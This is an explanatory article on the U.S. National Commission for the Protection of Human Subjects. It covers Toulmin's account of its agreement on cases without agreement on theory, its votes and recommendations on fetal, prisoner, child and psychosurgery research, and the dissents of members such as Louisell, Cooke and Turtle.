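# Bioethics commissions that agreed on cases despite disagreeing on theory

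## The National Commission and Toulmin's account of its agreement

The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, or National Commission for short, was an eleven-member panel that advised the United States government on the ethics of research on human beings from 1974 to 1978. It was the country's first bioethics commission, a body that a government appoints to work through moral questions in medicine and biology and recommend policy. Most of its recommendations became federal regulations.

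Philosophers also remember the commission for an observation by Stephen Toulmin, a British-born philosopher on its staff. He reported that its members had widely different moral outlooks and nearly always came close to agreement on what to recommend, but could not agree on why. If he was right, people can agree on answers to some hard moral questions without first agreeing on which moral theory is true.

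### Why Congress wanted a commission

The best-known of the scandals behind the National Commission was the Tuskegee syphilis study, which ran for forty years. In 1932 the U.S. Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, began to follow 600 Black men, 399 of them with syphilis, to record the natural course of the disease. According to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the researchers told the men they were treating them for "bad blood" and gave them free medical exams, meals and burial insurance. They did not obtain informed consent or offer the men penicillin, which was the standard treatment for syphilis by 1943. The study ended only after the Associated Press published a story about it in 1972.

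Doctors already knew of other cases in which researchers had picked people who were in a poor position to refuse. At Willowbrook, a New York state institution for children with intellectual disabilities, researchers deliberately infected children with hepatitis to study it. At the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, researchers injected live cancer cells into ailing patients without telling them what the injections contained. Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues (2020), in *Back to WHAT?*, discuss both as lessons from harm done in the name of research. Henry Beecher, a Harvard anesthesiologist, included both in a list of unethical studies he published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1966. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, the alarm over his article and the outcry over Tuskegee helped push Congress to act.

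A separate panel, though, had already conducted the Tuskegee inquiry before the National Commission began its work, as Albert Jonsen, one of the Commission's eleven members, pointed out in an oral history, *Albert Jonsen*, for the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). For the members, he said, Tuskegee was "a constant echo". Capron (2017), in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*, explains that Congress wanted a public examination of a broader range of problems, with the findings sent to Congress as well as to the executive branch.

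The other push came from abortion, which the Supreme Court legalized in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. That year, members of Congress proposed banning research on any fetus outside the uterus that had a beating heart, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Fetal Research and Applications* (1994). The virologist and Nobel laureate Frederick Robbins described one of the disputed experiments at a Senate Subcommittee on Health hearing on July 19, 1974, published as *Fetal Research, 1974*. Doctors in Boston had wanted to know whether a drug given to a pregnant woman reaches her fetus, since such a drug might treat syphilis in the womb. Their subjects did not have syphilis, so the experiment could help only future fetuses. Robbins conceded that people seriously questioned whether a woman who had decided on an abortion had any right to consent for the fetus.

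Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the hearing, called fetal research one of the most "highly charged, emotional issues" in American society. A week earlier, President Nixon had signed the Act that created the National Commission. Until the Commission made its recommendations, the Act banned federal funding for research on a living fetus before or after an induced abortion, unless the research aimed to help that fetus survive. The Commission, which had not yet met, would therefore have to begin with fetal research, a subject on which Americans were especially unlikely to agree.

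### Members and mandate

Congress, in *Public Law 93-348* (1974), set the number of members at eleven and required that exactly five, one short of a majority, be current or former researchers on human subjects. The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department funded most of the research in question, chose the members, and they chose their own chairman.

Five of the National Commission's eleven members were researchers. One was Kenneth Ryan, an obstetrician and chief of staff at the Boston Hospital for Women. The Commission's *Research Involving Prisoners* (1976) lists the other members' posts. The other four researchers were Joseph Brady, a behavioral biologist at Johns Hopkins; Robert Cooke, a physician and vice chancellor at the University of Wisconsin; Donald Seldin, head of internal medicine at the University of Texas at Dallas; and Eliot Stellar, a physiological psychologist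 and provost of the University of Pennsylvania. Of the remaining six members, Patricia King, David Louisell and Robert Turtle were lawyers. Jonsen, who taught bioethics in San Francisco, was a Roman Catholic priest at the time, Karen Lebacqz was a theologian by training, and Dorothy Height was president of the National Council of Negro Women. Gray (1995), who had been a sociologist on the Commission's staff, describes Louisell in *Bioethics Commissions* as deeply opposed to abortion and the group as deeply divided over it.

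Congress gave the commission four months to recommend policy on fetal research. The commission also had to say what valid consent requires when the subjects are children, prisoners or people living in mental institutions, and to report on psychosurgery (brain surgery meant to change behavior or emotions) and on how well research oversight worked. A more ambitious task was to identify the "basic ethical principles" that should underlie all research on human subjects and to write guidelines that put them into practice.

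The members could only advise, but the Secretary had to publish each recommendation within 60 days of receiving it and invite comment. Within another 180 days he had to decide whether to adopt it, and if he refused, he had to publish his reasons. This gave the members an incentive to write recommendations specific enough to become regulations, and such recommendations are harder to agree on than statements of ideals.

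Gray lists ten reports, which fill about 17 volumes with their appendices. The Belmont Report, among the shortest, is the one people still read. The members approved it in 1978 and the government published it in 1979. It names three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. Jonsen told OHRP that it was "just a small piece of the overall work" and that he had not expected people to pay it much attention. Most of the recommendations on particular groups came out before the members had approved the Belmont Report's text, though readers who know only that report can easily assume that the eleven members first agreed on three principles and then applied them.

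### The vocabulary of research ethics

An *institutional review board*, or IRB, is a local committee, usually at a university or hospital, that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Some institutions already had IRBs, but the Act that created the Commission required them at any institution applying for federal health research grants.

*Nontherapeutic research* is research that is not intended to benefit its subjects. The Boston drug test is an example. The members disliked the word, with good reason. Even a trial of a promising treatment includes steps that do nothing for the patient, such as assigning treatments at random or drawing extra blood, and some of those steps carry risks. Calling the whole trial "therapeutic" makes those risks hard to see. In *Research Involving Prisoners* the members therefore wrote, more clumsily, of research on practices with "the intent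 and reasonable probability" of improving the subject's health or well-being.

*Minimal risk* is roughly the risk that people meet in daily life or in a routine examination. An ordinary blood test on a healthy five-year-old would normally fall below this threshold, but a spinal tap done only to learn something useful for other children probably would not. A committee can therefore treat the two differently without first deciding how much a child is obliged to do for strangers.

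### What Toulmin reported

Toulmin (1982) began *Equity and Principles*, a lecture at a Toronto law school, with what onlookers had predicted for the commission. They expected a "Babel of rival opinions", and one wit joked that the country would now see matters of eternal principle decided by a vote of six to five. Toulmin had heard that the joke came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but he searched the files and could not find it. The prediction did not come true. By his account, the scientists never lined up against the other members, and the commission nearly always ended close to agreement, even on very detailed recommendations.

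Toulmin said the members agreed as long as they worked "taxonomically", taking up one hard type of case at a time and comparing it point by point with types that were easier to judge. People who repeat the story tend to omit this condition. He also said that when the members were not unanimous, they at least knew exactly what they disagreed about.

The disagreement came afterwards, when each member asked what principles justified the shared conclusion. The Catholics gave Catholic principles and the humanists gave humanist ones. They knew what they had agreed on, but "they could not agree why they agreed about it".

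Toulmin thought the members were plainly surer of their particular judgments, such as those about consent procedures for research on five-year-olds, than of the general principles that were supposed to support them. He concluded that the principles could not be what made the judgments secure. He suspected that an appeal to principle instead connects a moral judgment that any reflective person could reach to the rest of what a Catholic, a Jew or a humanist believes. He thought the members had revived casuistry, an old method of reasoning from settled cases to unsettled ones.

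One can accept Toulmin's observation but reject his conclusion. People are often surer of a result than of their explanation for it, in arithmetic as much as in ethics, but something general may still lie behind the result. The word "principles" also has two senses here. In Toulmin's account, the members were divided by principles that belong to whole religious or philosophical outlooks. The three principles in the Belmont Report are of a different kind, and all the members endorsed them.

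### Three levels of agreement

The trouble with "principles" goes away if one separates three levels at which people can agree. In a hypothetical case close to one of Toulmin's own, researchers want to test a new vaccine on a small group of healthy five-year-olds. The vaccine could benefit many other children, but only these few would bear the risk. Adults have already taken it safely, the worst anyone expects is a sore arm and a day of fever, and the researchers will ask the parents' permission and leave out any child who objects.

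The most concrete level is the *verdict*, a judgment on a specific case or a narrow class of cases. Here the verdict might be that the study may go ahead on those terms.

Above it are *middle-level principles*, general norms such as respect for persons, which people with different moral theories can accept. Agreeing on these principles does not guarantee agreeing on a case. Two members may both believe in respect for persons while one thinks a five-year-old's "no" is final and the other thinks her parents should decide.

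*Moral theory*, a systematic account of what makes acts right, is at the top. People who hold different theories can approve the study for different reasons. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, approves it because the expected good is large and the expected harm slight. A Kantian, who holds that one must never treat a person merely as a means, approves because the risk is no greater than those a child already faces, and because the researchers respect her refusal and her parents' authority. A Catholic who reasons from natural law might say that parents may let a child contribute in a small way to the common good as long as it does her no real injury.

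If the risk rises so that one child in a few thousand will fall seriously ill, the utilitarian redoes the calculation and, in a bad enough epidemic, still approves. The other two may already have stopped approving. Jonsen recalled that the commission's members nearly reached an impasse over this kind of research, which involved more than minimal risk, no direct benefit to the child and a great public need. When people agree on one case, how long they would keep agreeing as the cases change depends on reasons they may never have compared.

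### Sunstein and Rawls

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, coined the term *incompletely theorized agreement* for agreement on a result or a norm among people who do not agree on the deeper reasons for it. He had judges in mind. Judges who sit together have to decide the case in front of them, and can often do so only by setting aside the larger theoretical questions.

Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, explains the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different and sometimes conflicting religious and philosophical outlooks may all endorse the same basic principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. For example, a believer can base the principles on faith, and a secular citizen can base them on Kant or Mill.

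Rawls's citizens share a conception of justice for a whole society, and each can explain how it follows from, or at least fits with, the rest of their beliefs. Sunstein's judges may agree only on the outcome of one case. They need not have worked out their deeper reasons, and they may get on better if they don't try.

Benjamin applies Rawls's term "overlapping consensus" to the National Commission, quoting Toulmin's report as an instance of it. But Rawls meant agreement on the basic principles of a just society, and the members were agreeing on research rules. Sunstein's term, "incompletely theorized agreement", fits the verdicts more closely. Rawls's term does fit what happened afterwards, when each member found reasons for the conclusion in his or her own tradition.

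He also separates both from *compromise*, a settlement that members accept although some still prefer another outcome. His example is the British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which proposed to allow research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilization. Those who wanted no such research and those who wanted much more of it each got part of what they wanted, and members could sign without changing their minds. A compromise and an overlapping consensus look the same from outside because both produce a single recommendation signed by everyone.

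Philosophers still dispute Toulmin's account. Tom Beauchamp, who followed him as staff philosopher, does not accept that the members managed without shared principles. Other critics suspect that the apparent agreement was partly compromise, or partly a result of who was appointed. Toulmin's lecture cannot settle the dispute, since he cites no votes or transcripts and quotes no member's reasons. He was a well-placed witness, but the lecture is his recollection, and by then he was arguing against the rule of principles in law and ethics generally.

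## What the Commission decided on fetuses, prisoners, children and psychosurgery

The Commission printed its members' votes in two of its most disputed reports, on fetal research and on psychosurgery. In the report on prisoners, the members described a bargain instead of printing votes. Two of the eleven members dissented from the report on children. These records allow a rough check of Toulmin's recollection of how close the members came to agreement.

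In the two reports with votes, the commissioners were unanimous more often than not, though mostly on the easier questions. Otherwise, the majority outvoted a few members, opponents of a kind of research accepted it on strict conditions, or the members left the question to another body.

### Fetuses

The Commission delivered its report on fetal research on May 21, 1975. Louisell (1976), in *National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects*, reprinted the report's sixteen recommendations with the votes. Nobody voted against the main part of eleven of them.

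The members agreed that the government should encourage research intended to help the fetus, provided the mother consented and the father did not object. They also wanted to encourage research intended to treat the pregnant woman. Her consent alone was enough for this research, and researchers could expose the fetus to some risk as long as they kept it as low as her health needs allowed.

The Commission set stricter rules for research that would not benefit the fetus. If no abortion was planned, researchers could impose at most minimal risk. The knowledge they sought had to be important and unobtainable any other way, and they had to study animals and nonpregnant people first.

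Eleven out of sixteen makes the agreement look a little better than it was. One of the eleven only drew attention to a clause already in the Act, which protects people who refuse on grounds of conscience to take part in research. Another asked for the same standards in research that the government paid for abroad. The five recommendations that drew votes against were these:

| Recommendation | For | Against |
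|---|---|---|
| Allow nontherapeutic research on a fetus before an abortion, within the limits that apply to any other fetus in the womb | 8 | 1 |
| Allow nontherapeutic research during an abortion, or on a fetus outside the womb that cannot survive, if it is under 20 weeks and the research does not alter how long it lives | 8 | 1 |
| Keep research plans from determining a doctor's advice on whether, when or how to have an abortion | 6 | 2 |
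| Let research on abortion techniques continue as the law permits | 6 | 2 |
| Lift the federal ban on fetal research immediately | 9 | 1 |

All five questions concern abortion, including the last, since the ban covered research before or after an induced abortion. The vote totals show that on each question at least one of the eleven members did not vote.

The members voted twice on whether a father could veto nontherapeutic research on a pregnant woman. They gave him the veto by 8 to 1 where abortion was not at issue, but by only 5 to 4 where the woman expected to have one. They argued that he might become responsible for the child, which is a much weaker argument when nobody expects a birth. If the same nine people voted both times, three of them changed sides because the woman expected an abortion.

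Louisell also reprinted the members' account of their deliberations, which has a clearer example of how they could agree on a norm but disagree about a case. They accepted that a woman's decision to have an abortion does not change the protection her fetus is due. But they disagreed about a hypothetical study in which researchers would give pregnant women a drug that crosses the placenta and might injure a fetus two months later. Some members thought that if researchers could not give it to a woman who would carry her pregnancy to term, they could not give it to a woman who would have an abortion within two weeks either. Others thought the risk to the second woman's fetus was minimal, even allowing for the chance that she would change her mind, because the fetus would not live long enough to be injured.

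The members did not settle this, but they voted 8 to 1 to apply the same limits to both fetuses. They also recommended that a national review body decide on studies that raised "special problems" in interpreting those limits. This allowed members to vote for the recommendation while disagreeing about which drug studies it allowed.

### Prisoners

American drug companies in the 1970s tested many new drugs on prisoners. These were mostly phase 1 tests, in which healthy volunteers take a drug to help researchers find a safe dose, with no benefit to their own health. According to a 1975 industry survey that the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects used in its report, 14 companies had tested 71 substances on nearly 3,600 prisoners.

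On November 14, 1975, the Commission visited the State Prison of Southern Michigan at Jackson, the largest penitentiary in the country. Two drug companies, Parke-Davis and Upjohn, had put up buildings there for phase 1 tests, and about 800 of the 5,200 prisoners had joined the pool of volunteers. The visitors interviewed a sample of 80 men, including some who did not take part in research. The participants said they volunteered freely and could leave a study when they liked. Their main reason for volunteering was money, and their strongest complaint was that the companies paid too little. None of the 80 wanted the research to stop.

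One group of prisoners opened the meeting by saying the research unit was the only place in the prison where people did not die, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007). Their leader then asked the commissioners, "Just what is it that you think you are protecting us from?"

Smaller groups of members visited three other prisons. At Vacaville in California, an inmates' council could veto any study. At Walla Walla in Washington and Marquette in Michigan, members looked at programs for changing the behavior of difficult prisoners, which the prisons did not run as research.

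The Commission's staff also compared the Jackson volunteers with the other prisoners. Black men were almost 68 percent of the prisoners outside the research pool but only about 31 percent of those in it. The members pointed out that this might be an injustice, though not the usual one of researchers putting the risks on minorities. The volunteers thought the benefits of taking part outweighed the burdens, and white prisoners got more of the places.

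The Commission accepted that nearly all prisoners who took part in research considered themselves volunteers, but it did not find in prisons "a sufficiently high degree of voluntariness and openness". It reasoned that when people regularly do things they would avoid if they were stronger or better off, respecting them means protecting them from the pressures behind those choices. It conceded that respect could also be a reason to let prisoners choose for themselves.

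They had little trouble with two kinds of research. Researchers could study prisons and the effects of imprisonment if the risk was minimal, and could study treatments likely to improve the health of the prisoners who took part. Phase 1 testing was the problem. Some members opposed all research unrelated to the prisoners' own health, but they agreed to permit it under conditions. The main ones were:

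- the research had to meet an important social and scientific need, with compelling reasons for using prisoners and a fair distribution of its burdens;
- living conditions had to be adequate, which meant meeting seventeen standards, including no overcrowding, single cells for those who wanted them, working toilets and good medical care;
- prisoners had to have the chance to do other work for pay comparable to what they got for research;
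- a grievance committee that included elected prisoners had to be able to get complaints put right;
- parole boards could not take participation into account;
- prisoners had to be able to communicate with people outside without censorship.

Researchers had to prove that a prison met the conditions, and the head of the responsible federal department had to certify this after consulting a national ethical review body.

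This was a compromise in the strict sense, because members who still thought the research wrong agreed to allow it. It is hard to say which side gave up more. The members had found "serious deficiencies" in most prisons, so few could have met the conditions soon. A prison that did meet them might also have had trouble finding volunteers, since the men at Jackson volunteered mostly for the money and partly for better living conditions.

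The Commission did not reach even a compromise on a related proposal to let prisoners take part in studies at outside hospitals, alongside free volunteers and for equal pay. Some members liked the idea, but others thought the contrast with prison life would only make the offer harder to refuse. The Commission described both views and made no recommendation.

### Children

Beauchamp told a later federal bioethics council that research on children had stalled the Commission for about a year (*Children and Clinical Research*, 2006). The members could accept a study if the risk was minimal or if the child stood to benefit. They disagreed about studies with more than minimal risk and no expected benefit to the children in them.

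One side argued that a tight limit on risk would halt pediatric research and harm children who fell ill later. The other side argued that exposing a child to significant risk for other people's sake means using her to serve science, because she cannot consent as an adult can. Parents ordinarily make medical decisions for a child because the treatment is good for her, but this research would not be. Beauchamp recalled that most members were between the two sides and reluctant to choose.

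They eventually agreed, with two dissents, on a rule for the hardest cases. The result was the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Research Involving Children* (1977), which went to the President that September. As Beauchamp summarized the rule, researchers can do such a study if it meets three conditions:

1. The risk is only a minor increment over minimal risk.
2. The procedures are reasonably similar to ones the children have already experienced.
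3. The study is likely to produce generalizable knowledge that is important for understanding or improving the children's own disorder or condition.

For example, suppose researchers want to know how long a leukemia drug stays in the fluid around the brain and spine. They would like to do one extra spinal tap on each of 30 eight-year-olds with leukemia, who already have regular taps as part of their treatment. The results will come too late to change these children's care.

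An IRB would first ask about risk. A spinal tap hurts, sometimes causes a bad headache and very occasionally leads to something worse, so the risk is more than minimal. Whether it is only a minor increase over minimal risk is a matter of judgment. A board might well decide that it is if an experienced doctor does the tap, although another board could reasonably disagree.

The second condition is easier. These children have had several taps, so they know what they are agreeing to or refusing. The study also meets the third condition, because what it finds about leukemia could affect how doctors treat it. With the parents' permission and the child's agreement, the study could go ahead.

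If the researchers also want to do taps on the patients' healthy brothers and sisters for comparison, the board must refuse. The needle and the physical risk are the same, but the siblings have never had a tap and do not have leukemia. The rule therefore allows a risk to sick children that it forbids for healthy ones. The majority justified this on the grounds that the benefit would go to an identifiable class of children, those with the same disorder. Robert Turtle, one of the two dissenters, thought this singled out children who were already badly off. The other dissenter, Robert Cooke, objected that the majority could defend its recommendation only by appealing to usefulness.

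The rule does not cover the case that Jonsen remembered as a near impasse, in which healthy children bear more than a minor increase in risk because the public need is great. The members left such research to national review.

The vote was lopsided, but the nine people in the majority may not have shared a view of what children owe to science. Most of them had started out undecided, and the final rule gave each side something by allowing some research above minimal risk but setting a low limit on that risk. The key phrase in the regulations, "minor increase over minimal risk", remained vague, and decades later a National Academies committee was still examining what it and "vital importance" ought to mean.

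### Psychosurgery

Surgeons performed tens of thousands of lobotomies in the United States, mostly in the decade after 1945, then largely gave them up as psychiatric drugs arrived and reports of bad side effects accumulated. By the early 1970s a small number of surgeons were doing more precise operations, about 400 a year. Much of the public alarm was political. In 1967 three Boston doctors had suggested in a medical journal that brain disease might play a part in urban riots, and in 1972 news broke that three California prisoners had had brain surgery. In 1973 a Michigan court held in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health* that an involuntarily confined patient could not validly consent to experimental psychosurgery.

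Some critics wanted the Commission to recommend a ban on psychosurgery, but it refused, partly for factual reasons. It had paid for two studies, by teams at Boston University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that examined 61 patients of four surgeons. The members concluded that more than half had improved significantly and that none had suffered significant neurological or psychological impairment from the surgery. They also learned that of 600 patients treated by some of the most active surgeons, one was Black, two were Asian American and six were Hispanic, which did not support the fear that surgeons were operating on minorities to control them.

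The members made eight recommendations, five of them unanimously. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published them with the votes in *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977). The first unanimous recommendation was that, until a procedure had been shown to be safe and effective, surgeons should perform it only at a hospital with an IRB that the Department had approved for the purpose. For each patient, the board would have to check the surgeon's competence, the diagnosis, the plans for testing the patient before and after surgery, and the patient's consent.

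The conditions became stricter as a patient's freedom to refuse became more doubtful. For patients living in a mental institution voluntarily, a national psychosurgery board would also have to find that the operation had a demonstrable benefit for the patient's disorder. For prisoners, patients confined against their will and patients unable to consent, a court would have to approve as well, and the patient's objection would be final. One member, Patricia King, dissented from both recommendations because she wanted court review for voluntary patients too. The conditions for children, which included court approval and the consent of both parents, passed unanimously.

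King also abstained on a recommendation encouraging the Department to support more studies. In its other unanimous recommendations, the Commission called for a national register of operations, penalties that could include the loss of federal funds, and action by Congress to make sure surgeons complied.

The commissioners doubted a prisoner's consent to a drug test, but five months later they were willing to let a prisoner have brain surgery. They had always accepted research that might help the prisoner, and they thought it unfair to deny someone a possible treatment because he was locked up. They agreed with the Michigan court that confinement can weaken a person's ability to choose freely, but openly disagreed with it about denying prisoners such treatment.

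George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University, thought the favorable verdict on psychosurgery depended on how the Commission defined the term. Congress had defined psychosurgery as an operation on normal brain tissue to change behavior or emotions, or on diseased tissue if that was the "sole" object. The Commission changed "sole" to "primary" and also counted operations that relieve a patient's emotional response to pain without blocking the pain itself. In his summer 1977 editorial *The Attempted Revival of Psychosurgery*, Annas called pain a generally uncontroversial reason to operate and argued that only the redefinition "permitted this result".

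By his count, 15 of the 61 patients had had surgery for pain, and it had worked for 11 of them. Among the other 46 patients, the success rate was about 43 percent, down from more than half for the whole group. Twenty of those 46 had needed more than one operation. Counting each earlier operation as a failure brought the rate below 30 percent, which he said was lower than the placebo effect of surgery. He wanted the Department to send the report back.

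The members had explained their definition in the report. The law did not mention pain, doctors disagreed about whether operations for pain were psychosurgery, and the Commission followed its medical consultants on where to draw the line. The wider definition also brought more operations under review, so it did not simply favor the surgeons.

Annas's percentages also depend on what counts as success. The Boston University team reported very good results in 14 of its 27 patients and moderate improvement in 7 more. If moderate improvement counts, the pain patients matter much less. Eleven of them were in the MIT study, so at most 4 were among the 21 who improved at Boston University, and at least 17 of those 21 had surgery for something other than pain. Of the 7 MIT patients whose main symptom was depression, 5 got full or partial relief. In total, at least 22 of Annas's 46 improved, before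 counting any of the 16 remaining MIT patients, whose results were mixed.

His objection to the sample is harder to answer. Four surgeons had volunteered their patients for study, and surgeons worried about malpractice suits have good reason to leave out their failures. Neither team studied patients confined against their will or operations for violence, both of which were at issue in the Michigan case. The Commission called its evidence tentative, but it was even weaker than that suggests.

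Casey (2015) argues in *The Surgical Elimination of Violence?* that better data could not have ended the dispute over psychosurgery, even though much of it was about evidence and definitions. In his account, one side trusted standards and procedures, while the other asked what the surgery was ultimately for. If he is right, the commissioners could come close to unanimity partly because they all took the first side, at least in the report.

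### Which recommendations became regulation

Agreement among the members was a poor guide to what the government would adopt. The psychosurgery report fared worst with the government, though it never had more than one dissenter. The rule on children became regulation almost unchanged, even though the members had deadlocked over it for a year and two dissented.

The fetal recommendations became regulation fastest. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare issued its rule, *Protection of Human Subjects*, on August 8, 1975, eleven weeks after receiving the report, and lifted its moratorium on fetal research at the same time. Officials reasoned that Congress had created the Commission to represent the best judgment of the community, and that its members had already considered all the arguments the public had sent in.

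They let researchers try new methods of keeping a fetus alive until it could survive outside the womb, even though the Commission had wanted no research that altered how long a dying fetus lived. They also turned the father's right to object, which had passed by a single vote, into a requirement that he consent, arguing that the best way to find out whether a father objects is to ask him. They made exceptions for rape, for fathers whom researchers could not find or reach, and for research on the mother's own health needs.

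In 2001 the Department rewrote these rules, now Subpart B of the federal regulations on human subjects. A father's consent is now required only for research that could benefit the fetus alone, so it is no longer needed for nontherapeutic research, as the four outvoted members had wanted. Congress had already taken a side on the drug that crosses the placenta. A 1985 law requires the same standard of risk for a fetus whether the woman intends to have an abortion or to give birth.

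Subpart C, the rule the Department issued in 1978, dropped the Commission's compromise on prisoners. As the Institute of Medicine recounts, it kept much of the Commission's framework but left out the list of standards for living conditions. Under Subpart C, researchers with the Department's funding may study imprisonment, conditions that particularly affect prisoners as a class, and treatments likely to help the prisoners who take part. There is no category for testing new drugs on healthy prisoners, although members who opposed such testing had agreed to allow it in prisons with decent conditions.

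The Institute of Medicine quotes two scholars who attribute the "virtual elimination" of biomedical research in prisons and jails to the regulations. In 1997, 8 of New York State's estimated 9,456 prisoners with HIV were in clinical trials. The regulations were probably not the only cause of the decline. By the time the Commission reported, eight states had already moved to abandon research in their prisons, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons had announced that it would end medical experiments on its own prisoners.

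The Department proposed rules on research with children in 1978 and made them final in 1983, as Subpart D. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) lists four categories of research that the rules allow. An IRB can approve a study with minimal risk, one with more risk that may benefit the child, or one that meets the "minor increase" conditions. Any other study must go to the Secretary, who consults experts and invites public comment before deciding. This last category has no fixed limit on risk, so officials must still answer study by study the question that nearly brought the members to an impasse.

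Subparts B, C and D remain in force in 2026. The last general overhaul of the federal rules, which took effect in 2018, left all three unchanged except for a small exemption for studies that include prisoners only incidentally.

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare responded to the Commission's psychosurgery recommendations in November 1978, in its *Determination of the Secretary Regarding the Recommendation on Psychosurgery* (1978). Officials praised the Commission's study as "judicious" and repeated its finding that the surgery had worked in more than half the cases, but did not address Annas's objection to the definition. Nearly all psychosurgery took place in private practice, which the Department had no clear authority to regulate, and officials did not think that about 400 operations a year justified asking Congress for more authority. They proposed instead to help the medical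 profession set up a joint committee to issue voluntary guidelines and collect data.

For any surgery that the Department might pay for, officials promised stricter regulations than the Commission had recommended. These would ban the operation outright for children, prisoners, patients confined against their will and anyone unable to consent. The members had agreed unanimously to allow it for children in narrow circumstances, and all but King had agreed to do the same for the adults. Officials ruled out both "for the time being", citing public concern and the Commission's admission that it had seen no data supporting psychosurgery on children. The federal regulations on human subjects still have no subpart on psychosurgery.

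## Dissents and minority statements

The signed statements in the National Commission's reports on fetuses and children are the best evidence of what its members disagreed about. A vote of 9 to 2 on research with children shows only how many members objected. Two members may vote no for different reasons, and a member who votes yes may dislike the majority's published argument.

A group has reached a consensus when each member thinks the outcome is right, even if their reasons differ. In a compromise, some members would have chosen something else, but they accept the outcome as the best they could get or out of respect for the others. The recommendation on drug tests in prisons was a compromise. In a majority decision, the outvoted members accept only that the larger number wins. The 5 to 4 vote for a father's veto was a majority decision.

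A dissenter can reject the verdict, the majority's reason for it, or a fact the majority took for granted. New evidence can settle a dispute about a fact, and a better argument might satisfy someone who rejects only the reason, but someone who rejects the verdict wants a different rule.

### Louisell and Lebacqz on the fetus

David Louisell rejected the recommendations on research before and during abortion, along with the reasons and some of the facts behind them. The members had agreed that a fetus is due the same protection whether or not the woman plans an abortion, but they left a national review body to decide disputed applications of this principle. Louisell wanted a rule, without exceptions, that researchers do nothing to a fetus due for abortion that they could not do to one going to term. He called the national review an "escape hatch" and thought nobody could give a principled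 basis for an exception.

Some of Louisell's colleagues thought that a fetus that will die within two weeks cannot suffer an injury that takes two months to appear. Louisell replied that this argument "proves too much", because all of us will die anyway and researchers may not experiment on dying old people without their consent. His reply works against the view that a short future makes a subject matter less, but it is weaker against his colleagues, whose point was that this particular harm would never happen. His better arguments were that the woman might change her mind about the abortion and that the research would give scientists an interest in her having it.

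Louisell also argued on the utilitarians' own terms, so someone who did not share his view of the fetus could still accept his objection. The Commission had hired Battelle-Columbus Laboratories to study how far past medical advances had depended on research on living fetuses. Following a critique by Robert Cooke, a physician on the Commission, Louisell said Battelle had tried to prove that such research was indispensable when it should have tried to disprove this. He thought scientists could have done most of the supposedly necessary research under ordinary rules, because it was meant to help the fetus or did not invade its body.

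Karen Lebacqz said her statement mostly elaborated on the report. In the part on risk, which Albert Jonsen joined, she explained why the Commission set no limit on risk in research on a fetus during an abortion, or on a fetus outside the womb that cannot survive. The members counted two things as harm, lasting injury and pain. A dying fetus has no future for an injury to affect, so that left only pain, and several experts thought a fetus feels none. Lebacqz believed her colleagues had accepted the experts' view without saying so, although scientists were divided on it.

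If a fetus could feel pain before the twentieth week, she would change the recommendation to cap the risk at the stricter level allowed for any other fetus in the womb. She would also allow steps that relieve a dying fetus's pain even if they shorten its life, which the Commission had forbidden.

On other points, where Jonsen did not join her, she was more permissive than some of her colleagues. She would have let a woman who knew the risks delay an abortion for research, but not past the twentieth week. She would also have dissented if the ban on prolonging a dying fetus's life had stopped work on an artificial placenta. She argued that it is reasonable to suppose a fetus too young to survive has an interest in a device that would save others like it.

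Lebacqz and Louisell both later got much of what they wanted. The Department's 1975 rule met Lebacqz's concern about the placenta. The 1985 law on equal standards of risk, which Congress passed eight years after Louisell died, is close to the rule he had proposed. The same law bars federal funding for research that adds any risk of suffering, injury or death to a living fetus outside the womb that cannot survive, unless the research may help that fetus. Lebacqz had wanted to limit the risk to such a fetus only if it could feel pain, but Congress imposed a limit without settling whether it could.

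### Cooke and Turtle on sick children

Robert Cooke objected in his dissent, among other things, that the children's rule rested on utility alone. Robert Turtle's dissent was mainly about fairness, though people often remember both dissents as making the objection about utility.

Cooke wrote that the majority could invoke "only the principle of utility". He added that this was not in itself a breach of ethics, but that it showed the Commission's uncertainty. He would have accepted higher risks for children who could truly volunteer. For those who could not, he would have let parents consent to risks slightly above those of everyday life, if at least one parent also took part in the research and could withdraw the child. He also predicted that review boards would disagree about what counts as a "minor" increase in risk, since the Commission gave them neither a tradition to follow nor examples,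 and the term did remain vague.

Turtle asked why a sick child should bear a risk the rule forbids for a healthy one. The majority had pointed out that parents already let their children ski and play contact sports, but parents of healthy children do that too. It had also argued that the procedures were normal for sick children, who had been through them before. Turtle called this a "perversion" of the idea of minimal risk, because it made a child's existing burdens a reason to add more.

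He argued that if sick children were a special class at all, they needed more protection. Illness or sedation can make it harder for a child to object. A child who has spent months in a hospital may treat the staff almost as parents, and the real parents may find it hard to refuse the doctors they depend on.

Kenneth Ryan, the chairman, replied that Turtle had misunderstood the rule. It covered research on a disorder, which requires children who have it, so it could not shift research from healthy children to sick ones. Ryan's reply addresses the charge that researchers would use sick children for convenience, but not Turtle's deeper question, because when a study needs both patients and their healthy siblings, the rule still lets researchers do an extra spinal tap on the patients but not on the siblings.

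Turtle's statement also shows how much the members bargained to reach agreement on everything else. He wrote that they had reached "accommodations" with him in every area but one. He had doubted that parents could consent on a child's behalf, and his colleagues made the child's objection final. He had feared a "kiddie draft" in response to the next epidemic scare, and they required the Department to notify Congress before approving such research.

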